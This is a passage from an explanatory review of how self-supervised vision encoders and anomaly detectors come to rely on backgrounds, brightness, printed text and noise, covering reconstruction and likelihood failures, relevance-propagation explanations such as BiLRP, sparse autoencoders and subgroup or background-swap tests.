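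*Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2024) starts with the simplest autoencoder, in which the encoder and decoder compute only weighted sums. The best solution is principal component analysis, which finds the patterns of pixel change that account for most of the variation between images. In the bird example, the first pattern is the darkening of the 90 background pixels, which accounts for 76% of the variation. The bird accounts for the other 24%. In photographs, the leading patterns tend to be broad areas of light and dark.

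To test how useful these patterns are for recognising objects, Balestriero and LeCun made two filtered versions of TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The first kept only the patterns with the most variation, up to 90% of the total, and the second kept only those with the least, which together made up 20%. A supervised network trained and tested on each version reached 45% accuracy on the first and 55% on the second, even though the second lacked most of the variation that counts towards an autoencoder's reconstruction score. Still, 45% is far above chance, so the broad patterns contain some information about the object.

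The mismatch between the patterns needed to reconstruct an image and those needed to classify it depends on the images. On datasets without backgrounds, the two sets of patterns largely coincided, even when the representation was only a fifth of the size of the image. Backgrounds, finer distinctions between classes and higher resolution all increased the mismatch. For TinyImageNet, full agreement would have required a representation as large as the image.

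A large autoencoder can also encode the bird, and must do so to copy the picture perfectly. But Balestriero and LeCun found that the networks learned the patterns with the most variation first and the others far more slowly. When the rebuilt pictures look convincing, the encoder may still have learned little that helps in recognising objects.

They demonstrated this with pairs of autoencoders trained on ten ImageNet classes. In each pair, one network learned only to rebuild pictures, while the other also had to supply a classifier with information about the class. At the same reconstruction error, classification accuracy ranged from 50% to almost 90%. Reconstruction error is therefore a poor guide for choosing an encoder.

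Filling in hidden patches is a better task than plain copying. According to Balestriero and LeCun, hiding patches raises the ImageNet accuracy of one well-known autoencoder from about 50% to 74%. For simplified models that compute only weighted sums, they prove that hiding parts of the picture can help, but that training the network to remove added Gaussian noise makes no difference to a classifier, whatever the strength of the noise. How much hiding patches helps depends on their size and on the dataset. On a set of handwritten digits with plain backgrounds, hiding anything larger than single pixels did harm. It is hard to choose the right patches for a new dataset without labels, because the reconstruction error doesn't show which choice is best for recognising objects.

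### When the background dominates a probability score

Generative models learn how probable different pictures are. A natural way to find unusual pictures is to train such a model on ordinary ones and flag any new picture the model gives a low probability, or likelihood. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) shows how backgrounds can make this approach fail.

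They used a model called PixelCNN++, which estimates the probability of each pixel from the pixels before it. The logarithm of the likelihood is the sum over all pixels:

log p(x) = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + log p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) + …

A plain background pixel is easy to predict, so it lowers the log-likelihood much less than an object pixel does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model trained on clothes assigns a probability of 0.99 to each background pixel. A digit covers 10 of 100 pixels, with a probability of 0.1 each, and a coat covers 40, with a probability of 0.3 each. Each coat pixel is three times as probable as each digit pixel, as one would hope. But the log-likelihood is about −24 for the digit and −49 for the coat, because the digit leaves more of the image as plain background.

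Ren and colleagues trained their model on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small grey pictures of clothes and accessories on black, and tested it on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They report the probability that a random clothing picture gets a higher likelihood from the model than a random digit. A perfect detector would reach 1 and guessing would give 0.5, but the model reached 0.091, so it gave the digit the higher likelihood in about nine of ten comparisons. The likelihood had a correlation of 0.85 with the proportion of completely black pixels. They also found that background pixels contributed most to the likelihood of both clothes and digits.

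Their remedy is to train a second model on the same pictures after replacing some of the pixels at random, usually 10% to 20% of them. The noise destroys the shape of a coat but leaves the general balance of black and grey. The new score is the difference

log p(x) − log p₀(x)

where p₀ is the likelihood under the second model. If both models predict the background equally well, its contribution cancels out and mostly the object's remains. The detection score rose from 0.091 to 0.996. A model trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on photographs of house numbers improved from 0.095 to 0.931. Ren and colleagues first found the problem in DNA sequences, where the likelihood largely followed the share of two of the four bases, but there the method brought a smaller gain, from 0.626 to 0.755.

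For the image results, the researchers chose the amount of noise using a third collection as examples of unusual pictures. A user who doesn't know what to expect may have no such examples. *Multiscale Score Matching for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) reports a failed attempt to reproduce the results on clothes and digits with the published code. This failure doesn't refute the results, but it makes the near-perfect figure less certain than the diagnosis.

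Results from a different kind of generative model support this diagnosis. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Neural Rendering Generative Models* (2019) compared the 25 CIFAR-10 images with the highest likelihood to the 25 with the lowest. Background brightness had a large influence on likelihood, and images with dull backgrounds tended to score higher than images with strong contrast. The paper attributes this to the model's reconstruction step, since images close to the average image are easy to reconstruct.

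### Bright tumours in brain scans

In medicine, researchers often train anomaly detectors on healthy scans only. Many of these detectors rebuild each new scan and mark the places where the result differs from the original. Researchers hope that a network trained without tumours will replace a tumour with healthy tissue. But the size of the difference depends on how much brighter or darker the tumour is than the healthy tissue. A brightness difference of 0.5 produces a squared error of 0.25 per pixel, whereas a difference of 0.1 produces only 0.01.

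A computer can find a bright tumour without any training by marking every pixel above a certain brightness. This rule, called intensity thresholding, outperformed several deep learning methods in a 2021 study by Meissen and colleagues, according to *MedIAnomaly* (2024), a comparison of medical anomaly detectors. *MedIAnomaly* also tested the rule on BraTS2021, a collection of brain tumour scans, using FLAIR, a type of magnetic resonance image in which most tumour regions are bright. Thresholding had the second-highest Dice score, which is twice the area shared by the marked region and the true tumour, divided by the sum of their areas. It scored higher than advanced detectors based on diffusion models, which rebuild images by gradually removing noise.

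Brightness is a real sign of a tumour in these scans, so it isn't spurious in the way a watermark is. The result shows that a detector can do well on this test using brightness alone, but not that the trained detectors rely on it. A good score on bright tumours is therefore weak evidence that a detector has learned what healthy anatomy looks like, or that it would find a lesion of ordinary brightness. *MedIAnomaly* recommends comparing new methods with thresholding whenever the anomalies differ clearly in brightness. It also warns that its own test of marking anomalies pixel by pixel covers mainly prominent brain tumours, because few other scans have detailed annotations.

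Newer methods are designed to use more of the scan's structure. *IterMask3D* (2025) hides part of a three-dimensional brain scan, rebuilds it and gradually shrinks the hidden region. Fine structural detail from the scan guides the rebuilding. This is meant to reduce false alarms in normal tissue. The paper reports the best results so far for marking disease without labelled examples, but they remain below those of supervised methods. Fine detail can also mislead a detector, as it did with the factory detector that responded to pixel noise.

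### From coloured shapes to real photographs

Segmentation divides a picture into regions, ideally one for each object. Without labels, a method needs another rule to decide which pixels belong together, and similar colour is an obvious candidate. This rule works well when every object has a single colour.

*Benchmarking and Analysis of Unsupervised Object Segmentation from Real-world Single Images* (2023) illustrates the limits of simple synthetic scenes with Slot Attention, a network that divides a picture among several "slots" and learns by rebuilding it from them. The network perfectly separates the objects in three synthetic images but clearly fails on three real photographs. The paper points to the far more varied shapes and appearances of real objects. Six pictures can only illustrate the problem, and they don't isolate colour as its cause.

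Bishop (2020), in *Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation through Cross-Instance Representation Similarity*, argues more directly against grouping by colour. A person in a red shirt and blue trousers consists of several colour regions. These regions can be identified as one object because shirts and trousers appear together in the same arrangement in many pictures. Methods that group the pixels of one picture by colour miss this. Bishop built a synthetic dataset to test this weakness and reports that a model designed to use similarities across pictures succeeded where colour clustering failed.

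Bishop also cites Invariant Information Clustering, then the leading label-free method, which classified 72.3% of pixels correctly when the only classes were sky, ground and vegetation, but 27.7% on a fuller version of the same dataset with more complicated regions. Bishop attributes the drop to the method's reliance on uniform colours and textures. The number of classes probably also explains part of the drop, since guessing among three classes is right a third of the time.

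Later methods replaced colours with the representations of self-supervised encoders. In *Image Segmentation-based Unsupervised Multiple Objects Discovery*, Kara, Ammar and colleagues (2022) represent small patches of a picture with DINO, measure how similar the patches are and use k-means to group the pixels by those similarities. They start with two groups and add more until the area assigned to objects no longer grows noticeably.

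The groups are unlabelled, so the researchers need a rule to decide which are objects. They treat the largest group by area as background and all the others as possible objects. To train another model that filters out mistakes, they select rectangular regions likely to contain an object, and give lower scores to regions with little variation in colour or brightness.

These assumptions suit many photographs, but each fails in predictable cases. A gull that fills most of the frame would count as background under the area rule, and a plain white one would score lower for its uniform colour. A shadow that formed its own group would count as a possible object, and later filtering would have to remove it. Any remaining mistakes can also affect a detector that uses the resulting masks as pseudo-labels.

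Villa-Vásquez and Pedersoli (2024) note in their survey, *Unsupervised Object Discovery*, that researchers still don't agree on how to define object discovery. Some methods look for one prominent object per picture, some look for several, and others also treat the background as a component of the scene. A shadow on a lawn may therefore be an error for a method that looks for one prominent object but a legitimate region for one that includes the background.

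### Do current encoders avoid the problem?

*DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo et al., 2025) describes one of the strongest self-supervised encoders, a network with 7 billion parameters. The network learns mainly by self-distillation, so its training doesn't reward it for copying the brightness of every pixel. Earlier encoders in this family had a different weakness. Those with more than about 300 million parameters became worse at representing individual patches during long training runs, although their size was supposed to help. DINOv3 counteracts this with an added training step called Gram anchoring, and its patch representations stay clean even at high resolution.

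The encoder must record more than light and dark areas to support the segmentation results that Siméoni and colleagues report. With the encoder frozen, their system scored 63.0 on ADE20k, a standard segmentation test, beating specialised systems whose encoders were trained further for the task. The score is the area shared by the predicted and true regions as a percentage of the area they cover together, averaged over the classes.

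But the test doesn't show what would happen without labels. The part of the system that turns the frozen representations into regions learns which differences matter from masks drawn by people. In the bird example, a person who marks the birds in some of the pictures teaches the system to ignore the background, however much it varies. K-means doesn't use masks, so it still divides the data along the largest differences. In a good representation, these may separate birds from sky, grass from water, or day from night.

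Better representations make it much easier to separate an object from its surroundings, but someone still has to specify which of the two is wanted. In the DINOv3 paper, for example, Siméoni and colleagues show what the encoder has learned about a subject by applying principal component analysis to its patch representations and displaying the three leading components as colours. For very high-resolution pictures of a single subject, they first remove the background so that the analysis concentrates on the subject.

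## How can one see what a model trained without labels relies on?

Colouring a picture's patches by their principal components shows which parts an encoder represents alike, but not why it gives two different pictures similar representations. With supervised classifiers, researchers often answer this kind of question with a heatmap, which colours each pixel by how much it contributed to a class score, such as the score for "bird". An encoder trained without labels has no class score. It outputs hundreds or thousands of unnamed numbers, and a person would learn very little from a heatmap for each one.

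Researchers can explain a score that can be computed without labels. For an encoder, this is the similarity between two pictures, and for an anomaly detector, it is the anomaly score. Researchers could instead wait until someone has built a classifier on the encoder, such as one for birds, and explain that classifier's score. But they would have to repeat the work for every application, and they would find the flaw only after the encoder was in use.

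### Tracing a score back to the pixels

Both kinds of explanation build on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which researchers first developed for classifiers. LRP starts from the score and works backwards through the network, one layer at a time. Each neuron divides its share of the score, called its relevance, among the neurons in the layer below in proportion to what they contributed:

Rⱼ = Σₖ Rₖ · zⱼₖ / (z₁ₖ + z₂ₖ + …)

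Here zⱼₖ is the input that neuron k received from neuron j, which is j's activity multiplied by the weight of the connection. If a neuron with a relevance of 8 received 3 from one neuron and 1 from another, those two neurons get relevances of 6 and 2. The relevances of the pixels form the heatmap. In a network without bias terms, which are constants that a layer adds to its inputs, the pixels' relevances add up to the original score.

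Dividing relevance strictly in proportion to contributions causes trouble when the contributions nearly cancel. If a neuron with a relevance of 1 received contributions of 5 and −4 from two neurons, it passes back relevances of 5 and −4, both much larger than its own. Some versions of LRP therefore give positive contributions extra weight. Increasing them by half turns the 5 into 7.5, and the two neurons get relevances of about 2.1 and −1.1. This makes the heatmap less noisy, but the heatmap then depends on the weight the user chooses. A survey, *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025), notes that LRP essentially replaces the network's computations with linear approximations.

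### Splitting a similarity into pairs of regions

*Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (Eberle, Büttner and colleagues, 2020) extended LRP to similarities with a method called BiLRP. The similarity is a dot product, which multiplies each number in one picture's representation by the corresponding number in the other's and adds up the products. Because the similarity depends on both pictures, BiLRP assigns each contribution to a pair of regions, one in each picture.

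BiLRP runs LRP separately for every number in both representations. If Rᵢₘ is the contribution of region i in the first picture to the m-th number, and R′ⱼₘ is the contribution of region j in the second picture, the pair contributes

Rᵢⱼ = Rᵢ₁R′ⱼ₁ + Rᵢ₂R′ⱼ₂ + …

Suppose an encoder computes only two numbers from a photograph, b + d and 2d, where b is 1 if there is a bird and d is 1 if the scene is dark. Two photographs of birds in the dark both have the representation (2, 2), so their similarity is 2 × 2 + 2 × 2 = 8. Bird and darkness each contribute 1 to the first number in both photographs, so each of the four pairings of a feature in one photograph with a feature in the other adds 1 × 1 = 1 to the similarity. Only darkness contributes to the second number, which adds another 2 × 2 = 4 to the pairing of darkness with darkness.

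| | Bird in photograph 2 | Darkness in photograph 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bird in photograph 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Darkness in photograph 1 | 1 | 5 |

The pairing of the two birds accounts for only an eighth of the similarity score, although someone who sees two birds and a high score might conclude that the encoder has matched the birds. Without the bird in the second photograph, the similarity falls only from 8 to 6.

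A 224 by 224 photograph has 50,176 pixels, so there are about 2.5 billion ways to pair a pixel in one photograph with a pixel in another. Researchers add up the pairs' scores over larger patches and draw the strongest patch pairs as lines between the two photographs.

Eberle and colleagues tested BiLRP on a problem with a known answer. They trained a small network to count the matches between two sequences of six digits, which it did almost perfectly, so the matching digits are the correct explanation. BiLRP came closer to that explanation than three simpler methods, and it worked best with a small extra weight on positive contributions. Nobody can tune the weight this way for a real encoder, because the correct explanation is unknown.

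They then applied BiLRP to VGG-16, an older supervised network, and found some unexpected matches. In one pair of photographs, the similarity came from a small white calf at the side, not from the two large animals they had expected the network to match. In video frames of a footballer taking a corner kick, much of the similarity came from the motionless corner flag. The similarity score alone would have made the network seem better at recognising a moving player than it was.

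The explanations also showed that when VGG-16 compared faces, its last layer of features matched little besides the eyes or the nose, whereas a middle layer matched many parts of the face. The researchers suspected that the last layer had lost details needed to tell people apart, so they tested both layers on a set of 605 people. A classifier built on the middle layer was right 62% of the time, compared with 19% for the last layer.

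### Printed text on X-rays

Kauffmann and colleagues used BiLRP to study PubMedCLIP, CLIP, SimCLR and Barlow Twins. The figures below come from their August 2024 preprint and may differ from those in the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025.

In pairs of X-rays from COVID-19 patients, the BiLRP lines joined printed annotations rather than areas of the lungs. On a map that places scans with similar representations close together, the scans grouped more by the collection they came from than by whether the patient had COVID-19.

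They then applied ordinary LRP to the COVID-19 classifier built on this representation and found a likely reason for its false alarms. Marks in the upper right corner of a scan counted toward a negative classification. The NIH collection supplied 2,552 of the 2,720 negative scans used for training, so its marks strongly predicted a negative label. Negative scans from the mixed collection had different marks, and the classifier often called them positive. The 40% false alarm rate on that collection comes from only 25 scans, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 59%.

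BiLRP needed no information about where the scans came from to highlight the text, which is its main advantage over comparing accuracy between collections. PubMedCLIP's reliance on text probably didn't come from X-rays. According to *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, an article by BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work, the model inherited it from CLIP.

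The heatmaps make text a plausible cause of the false alarms, but they don't show how many it caused. The preprint doesn't report what happens when the text is erased from the scans, and the two collections may also differ in their scanners and patients.

### Logos on trucks and a repair for CLIP

Kauffmann and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell eight kinds of truck apart and tested them on 400 photographs, before and after inserting a logo like one often found on pictures of garbage trucks. The logo reduced the CLIP classifier's accuracy from 85.0% to 80.5%, a net loss of 18 correct answers. The classifiers for SimCLR, Barlow Twins and a supervised network lost at most 0.6 points. With the logo present, more than half of the CLIP classifier's errors were other trucks mistaken for garbage trucks, compared with less than 15% for the others. The text of the preprint's supplement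 gives CLIP's original accuracy as 86.6% instead of 85.0%, but this discrepancy is smaller than the effect of the logo.

To repair CLIP, they removed the early-layer feature maps that responded most strongly to text. A feature map records where in the picture one of the network's filters responds.

| Feature maps removed | Accuracy, original trucks | Accuracy, trucks with logo |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.0% | 80.5% |
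| 1 | 85.0% | 83.8% |
| 2 | 84.8% | 84.0% |
| 5 | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| 10 | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| 20 | 81.2% | 81.2% |

Removing one map recovered most of the lost accuracy, and removing five recovered all of it without reducing accuracy on the original pictures. This is much stronger evidence than a heatmap alone, because changing the suspected part of the network changed the errors as predicted. However, removing 20 maps lowered accuracy by almost 4 points on both sets, and someone without test pictures containing an inserted logo would find it hard to know how many maps to remove. The repair could also harm other uses of CLIP, such as sorting shops by their signs, which depends on the text.

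### People with fish

BiLRP also revealed that CLIP, SimCLR and Barlow Twins match pictures of fish largely by the people in them. CLIP responded to faces, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins responded more to bodies, which random cropping favours when they are large and central. Kauffmann and colleagues used a separate person detector to divide the test pictures into those with and without people. Because some kinds of fish appear with people far more often than others, the researchers limited the weight of each kind in the group with people to that of ten pictures.

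| Encoder | All fish pictures | With people | Without people |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 86.5% | 83.8% | 82.5% |
| SimCLR | 82.2% | 78.6% | 78.4% |
| Barlow Twins | 83.1% | 75.6% | 81.1% |
| Supervised | 86.2% | 84.2% | 81.9% |

Barlow Twins fits the explanation well, because its accuracy fell much further on pictures with people than on pictures without them. SimCLR's accuracy fell equally far in both groups. People could still be the cause, since a classifier that recognises a tench by the angler holding it will also fail when the angler is missing. But the supervised network, whose heatmaps centred on the fish, lost 4.3 points on the pictures without people, more than SimCLR did. Those pictures must therefore also be harder for some other reason.

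The sample is also small. There are 16 kinds of fish, each counting as at most ten pictures, so one percentage point in the group with people corresponds to fewer than two pictures. SimCLR lost 3.6 points and the supervised network lost 2.0, a difference that could easily be chance.

The types of error are more informative. When the SimCLR and Barlow Twins classifiers misidentified a fish pictured with a person, more than 70% of their wrong answers were among the six kinds of fish that most often appear with people, compared with 55.4% for the supervised network.

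CLIP's heatmaps showed a strong response to faces and hardly any to fish, yet its classifier was about as accurate as the supervised one on pictures with people. The heatmaps were right about the response to faces, but anyone who used them to predict which encoder would fail most often on these pictures would have been wrong.

### Finding noise that a heatmap can't show

The factory detector that Kauffmann and colleagues studied scores a picture by its squared distance from pictures of intact products, with the nearest ones counting most. LRP divides the score among the intact pictures, then divides each distance among the pixels. In pictures of damaged products, most of the relevance fell on the damage, but a noticeable part was scattered over the background, and the pixel heatmap did not show why.

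To find it, they broke the pictures down by frequency. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradations of light (low frequencies) to grain that changes from one pixel to the next (high frequencies). They added a step that converts the picture into these patterns and back again. The picture comes out unchanged, and so does its score, but the backward pass can stop at the patterns instead of the pixels. For an intact picture u and patterns v₁, v₂ and so on, the squared distance splits exactly into

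‖x − u‖² = (v₁·(x − u))² + (v₂·(x − u))² + …

With two pixels, the two patterns are (1, 1)/√2, in which both pixels change together, and (1, −1)/√2, in which they change in opposite directions. If a new picture is brighter by 0.5 at one pixel and 0.3 at the other, the squared distance is 0.34. The first pattern accounts for 0.32 of it and the second for 0.02, so the change is mainly in overall brightness. If one pixel is brighter by 0.4 and the other darker by 0.4, the squared distance is 0.32, and the second pattern accounts for all of it. A pixel heatmap would show two similar pixels in both cases.

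The damage appeared mostly at middle frequencies. At high frequencies, the detector responded to the edge of a bottle, specks on a pill, the grain of wood and the bristles of a toothbrush, none of which normally indicates a defect.

This explains why the detector missed more defects after the switch to smoother resizing. Losing the fine grain lowered all the anomaly scores, so more damaged products fell below the threshold. The F1 score, which combines the share of defects found with the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 0.92 to 0.80. If someone noticed the problem, choosing a new threshold for the smoother images would presumably recover some of the loss.

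The detector's sensitivity to noise also depends on how it measures distance. Suppose a defect changes 10 pixels by 0.5 and noise changes 1,000 pixels by 0.05. If the detector adds up the plain differences, the defect contributes 5 and the noise 50. If it adds up their squares, both contribute 2.5. With fourth powers, the defect contributes 0.625 and the noise only about 0.006. The measured F1 scores followed the same order after the change in resizing, at 0.74 with plain differences, 0.80 with squares and 0.83 with fourth powers.

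PatchCore, a more advanced detector that compares the features of a pretrained network, was also affected. Its F1 score fell from 0.92 to 0.85, and on toothbrushes from 0.89 to 0.64.

The fix was to blur every picture slightly before training and testing. With the new resizing, this raised the squared-distance detector's score from 0.80 to 0.93 and PatchCore's from 0.85 to 0.96. These scores are averages over only the five of 15 product types on which the simple detector had worked well at first. Blurring might hurt the detection of very fine defects, such as hairline scratches.

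### Is the training method to blame, or the data?

Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that failures of this kind come less from the data than from the training method. Comparing CLIP with SimCLR can't confirm this, because the two differ in both data and method. CLIP learned from captioned pictures from across the internet, whereas standard SimCLR encoders learn from ImageNet photographs without captions. Either difference could explain why only CLIP responded to the logo. A fair test would train both methods on the same pictures.

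The fish results allow a better comparison because the SimCLR, Barlow Twins and supervised encoders had the same architecture and, in their standard versions, learned from the same ImageNet photographs. Only the supervised encoder focused on the fish, so the training task does make a difference. But the supervised encoder also had additional data, since ImageNet's labels include the names of these 16 kinds of fish.

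The clearest evidence comes from the factory detector, because the three distance measures gave different results on the same pictures. Even there, the fix was to blur the pictures, which could equally be called cleaning the data.

The X-ray experiment points to the data instead. Only one collection had COVID-19 cases, so the source of a scan was a very good clue to the diagnosis, and a classifier could have used that clue with any encoder that recorded the source. The camera traces that Stojnić and colleagues studied also point to the data, since the interference changed when the captioned pictures changed, even though the training method stayed the same.

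The results support only the conclusion that the training method influences which features become prominent in the representation, and that the data determine whether those features go together with the right answer. More pictures of the same kind may therefore not help, as Kauffmann and colleagues argue, but different pictures could.

### Sorting many heatmaps at once

Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, to find recurring patterns in heatmaps when there are too many for a person to look through. It computes an LRP heatmap for every picture in a class, shrinks the heatmaps to a common size and clusters them. If a classifier recognises most horses by their shape and some by a watermark, the heatmaps of the watermarked pictures tend to form their own cluster, with a bright spot in the same corner. A person then needs to look at only a few heatmaps from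 each cluster.

SpRAy compares heatmaps position by position, so it works better for features in a fixed place, such as a watermark, than for people, who may stand anywhere in the picture. It also starts from a class score. Applying the same idea to BiLRP would mean clustering explanations of pairs of pictures, and 10,000 pictures form about 50 million pairs.

Kauffmann and colleagues instead averaged the COVID-19 classifier's LRP heatmaps within each group of scans, which brought out the marks in the upper right corner. But to do this they had to know which collection each scan came from. For the encoders, they show BiLRP explanations of a small selection of pairs, so the reader can't tell how typical these are.

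Pahde and colleagues (2025) later extended the classifier-based approach in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, where they both find artefacts in medical data and correct the models that rely on them. They report success on four datasets with older networks and with vision transformers, the type of network behind most current encoders.

### Looking for features inside the encoder

A sparse autoencoder takes a different approach and looks for the features an encoder uses across a whole collection of pictures. Researchers train this small additional network on the encoder's output for individual patches. It approximates the representation e of each patch as a sum:

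e ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each dₖ is a direction the autoencoder learns, zₖ is the strength of that direction in the patch, and b is a constant. There are usually many more directions than numbers in e, but training favours solutions in which only a few strengths are nonzero. Researchers hope that each direction will then correspond to something recognisable, such as water or fur. They interpret a direction by looking at the patches in which it is strongest.

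The method doesn't need labels or a particular pair of pictures, so it could reveal a spurious feature that nobody suspected. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared several encoders and found directions that responded only in DINOv2, including some for perspective and depth, such as lines running towards a vanishing point. It also found directions in SigLIP, which learns from images and captions as CLIP does, that responded both to pictures of a thing and to text about it. This fits the evidence that matching images with captions encourages reliance on printed text.

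*Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) examined a DINO encoder and found that different tasks draw on different features. Segmentation, for example, relied on boundary features. Some features appeared only in the encoder's registers, which are extra slots that belong to no particular patch. These features represented properties of the whole scene, such as illumination or motion blur. A DINO encoder can therefore represent how dark a photograph is separately from the objects in it.

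Classification relied on features that the paper calls "Elsewhere" detectors. They respond only when an object is present, but to the parts of the picture around it and not to the object itself. A person who saw such a feature respond to the sky around a gull could easily mistake it for a sky detector and conclude that the classifier relied on the background. To tell the two apart, one would have to check whether the feature also responds to an empty sky.

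A separate question is how often people can recognise what a direction stands for. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) tested three types of sparse autoencoder on three encoders (DINOv2, ViT and SigLIP) and three sets of photographs. They divided each picture into 16 squares and had one model describe every square in words. They then gave a language model the descriptions from five pictures in which a direction was strong, along with the strengths, and asked it to infer what the direction stood for. The language model then had to predict the strengths in ten more pictures, using only this explanation and the descriptions of those pictures. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths, so a perfect explanation would reach 1.

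The autoencoders reproduced the encoders' output well, accounting for 89% to 99% of its variation. But the average explanation score ranged from 0.02 to 0.43 across the 27 combinations. The best result came from DINOv2 with a type of autoencoder in which fewer than 1% of the directions were active at a time. The simplest type was far less sparse, with about half of its directions active. Other common measures of a direction's interpretability did not agree with this score and mostly did not agree with one another.

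The low scores may partly reflect the test, because short descriptions of colours, shapes and textures in a sixteenth of a picture leave out a lot. Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say how much the autoencoders contribute to the low scores. When they shuffled the descriptions, the score dropped to about zero, so the descriptions did carry relevant information. In a survey, people's scores correlated with the language model's at 0.62 (plausible range 0.13 to 0.87), but the survey covered only two directions and 14 pictures.

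A direction could be a spurious feature even if nobody can describe it, and a convincing description may be wrong. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) therefore treats each description as a hypothesis. If a direction seems to stand for sand, researchers can reduce its strength inside the network and check whether the output changes as it would if the image had no sand.

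*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) presents a method that is meant to avoid human inspection, which the paper describes as impossible to scale. The method maps how internal features of a vision transformer feed into one another, then searches for features that the model relies on for a class but that rarely accompany that class in an unbiased environment. The paper gives examples for freight cars and hummingbirds. The search still requires a class and a person to decide what counts as an unbiased environment.

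### Where a model responds and what it responds to

A heatmap shows where the relevant pixels are but not which of their properties matters. If it highlights a gull, the model may be responding to the outline, the white plumage or just a bright patch of about the right size. The explanations for fish have the same ambiguity. SimCLR matched the people's bodies, but the relevant property could have been skin, clothing or the way the arms hold something up.

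People tend to interpret a heatmap in the way that seems most natural to them. If it highlights the object they care about, they may stop looking, even though the model could be using the object's brightness. A heatmap is therefore more useful for spotting a possible problem than for ruling one out. Relevance on a copyright mark is a clear warning, since no property of the mark should matter, but relevance on the bird could come from either a good model or a bad one.

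Properties of the whole picture are especially easy to miss. If an encoder matches two photographs because both are dark, the contribution spreads over thousands of pairs of patches, and each pair gets very little. Drawings of BiLRP explanations leave out pairs with values near zero, so darkness could account for much of the similarity yet barely show in the drawing. The problem was milder with the factory detector, where noise appeared in the pixel heatmap only as faint specks. The frequency version of the heatmap exposed the noise, but the researchers had to choose to look at frequencies. Someone who suspects brightness or colour would similarly need to separate that property from the rest of the picture.

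## Which tests reveal the problem, and do supervised models do better?

Someone who suspects that a model relies on brightness can test this without looking inside it. They can darken the scene but not the bird, or compare the model's accuracy on birds in dark and light scenes. Such behavioural tests measure how much a feature changes the model's answers, which a heatmap doesn't do, but they only cover features the tester has thought of.

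### Accuracy by subgroup

The simplest test is to compute accuracy separately for each subgroup, such as birds on dark backgrounds. Researchers often use Waterbirds, a dataset that combines birds from one set of photographs with backgrounds from another. It has two kinds of bird and two kinds of background, which give four subgroups. About 5% of the training pictures show a mismatch, such as a water bird on land, according to *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025).

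Suppose that 950 of 1,000 test pictures show birds on matching backgrounds and 50 show birds on mismatched ones. A classifier that looks only at the background has an average accuracy of 95%, but it gets every mismatched bird wrong, so its worst-subgroup accuracy is zero. Researchers usually report both numbers and try to close the gap between them, as in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025). As an example of a good result, the repair method in *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reached 85.6% in the worst subgroup, and 83.0% on a harder version of Waterbirds with no mismatched training pictures.

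The test requires labels for the background as well as the bird, and it doesn't measure the effect of features that nobody labelled. Scores for the rarest subgroups also tend to be the least reliable. With 50 pictures and a true accuracy of 80%, the measured accuracy could easily be from 69% to 91%. Taking the lowest of several such measurements tends to make a model look worse than it is.

A low score could also be due to the classifier rather than the encoder. In an extreme example, *Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Vision Models* (2025) trained classifiers on frozen encoders with only one picture of each kind of bird. On DINOv2, average accuracy was 57.1% with randomly chosen photographs and 82.1% with synthetic pictures made for training the classifiers. With the synthetic pictures, the other three encoders all scored between 77.8% and 78.0%, one of them without any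 variation between runs, perhaps because their classifiers gave nearly every picture the same answer. Accuracy by subgroup would show whether they did, because such a classifier scores close to zero on one kind of bird.

Test scores even depend on how the features are scaled. Whitening transforms the features so that they vary equally and no longer correlate with one another. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) reports that whitening raises the worst-subgroup accuracy of linear classifiers, including those on a frozen DINO encoder. Two papers can therefore report different Waterbirds scores for the same encoder if only one of them whitens the features.

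### Changing the background

A more direct test is to cut out the bird, paste it onto another background and check whether the model's answer changes. But the pasted bird may have unnatural edges or lighting, and these alone could make the model fail. A good test therefore also includes birds pasted onto new backgrounds of the *usual* kind. Both sets of pictures then contain the same artefacts, so the difference in accuracy between them measures the effect of the background.

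Gupta, Moses and Lu (2025), in *Representation Learning Methods for Single-Cell Microscopy are Confounded by Background Cells*, used this design on pictures of yeast. To find where in a cell a protein is located, for instance in the nucleus, biologists usually crop a picture around that cell, but the crop also contains parts of its neighbours. Gupta and colleagues kept the central cell and swapped the neighbours. All three leading models they tested were sensitive to the swap. Accuracy in locating the protein was up to 15.8% lower when the neighbours had it in a different place from the central cell than when they had it in the same place.

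Neighbouring cells are a useful clue in ordinary images because cells of the same strain usually have the protein in the same place. But they mislead the model about cells that differ from those around them, which are the cells that make single-cell analysis worthwhile. Gupta and colleagues found that this error also affects estimates of how many cells have the protein in each location.

Supervised models have a similar weakness. *Grad-CAMO* (Gopalakrishnan, Ma and Xie, 2024) used heatmaps to show that supervised models of single cells exploited background noise.

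The benchmark *CP-BG-1M* separates crowding from other clues in a cell's surroundings. It contains about a million pictures of single cells treated with different compounds and shows every cell in four versions. Some versions reveal the background, and others replace it with a signal that shows only how crowded the cells are. Crowding can identify a compound because a toxic one leaves fewer cells alive. If a model gets worse without the background and partly recovers with the crowding signal, it was relying on crowding.

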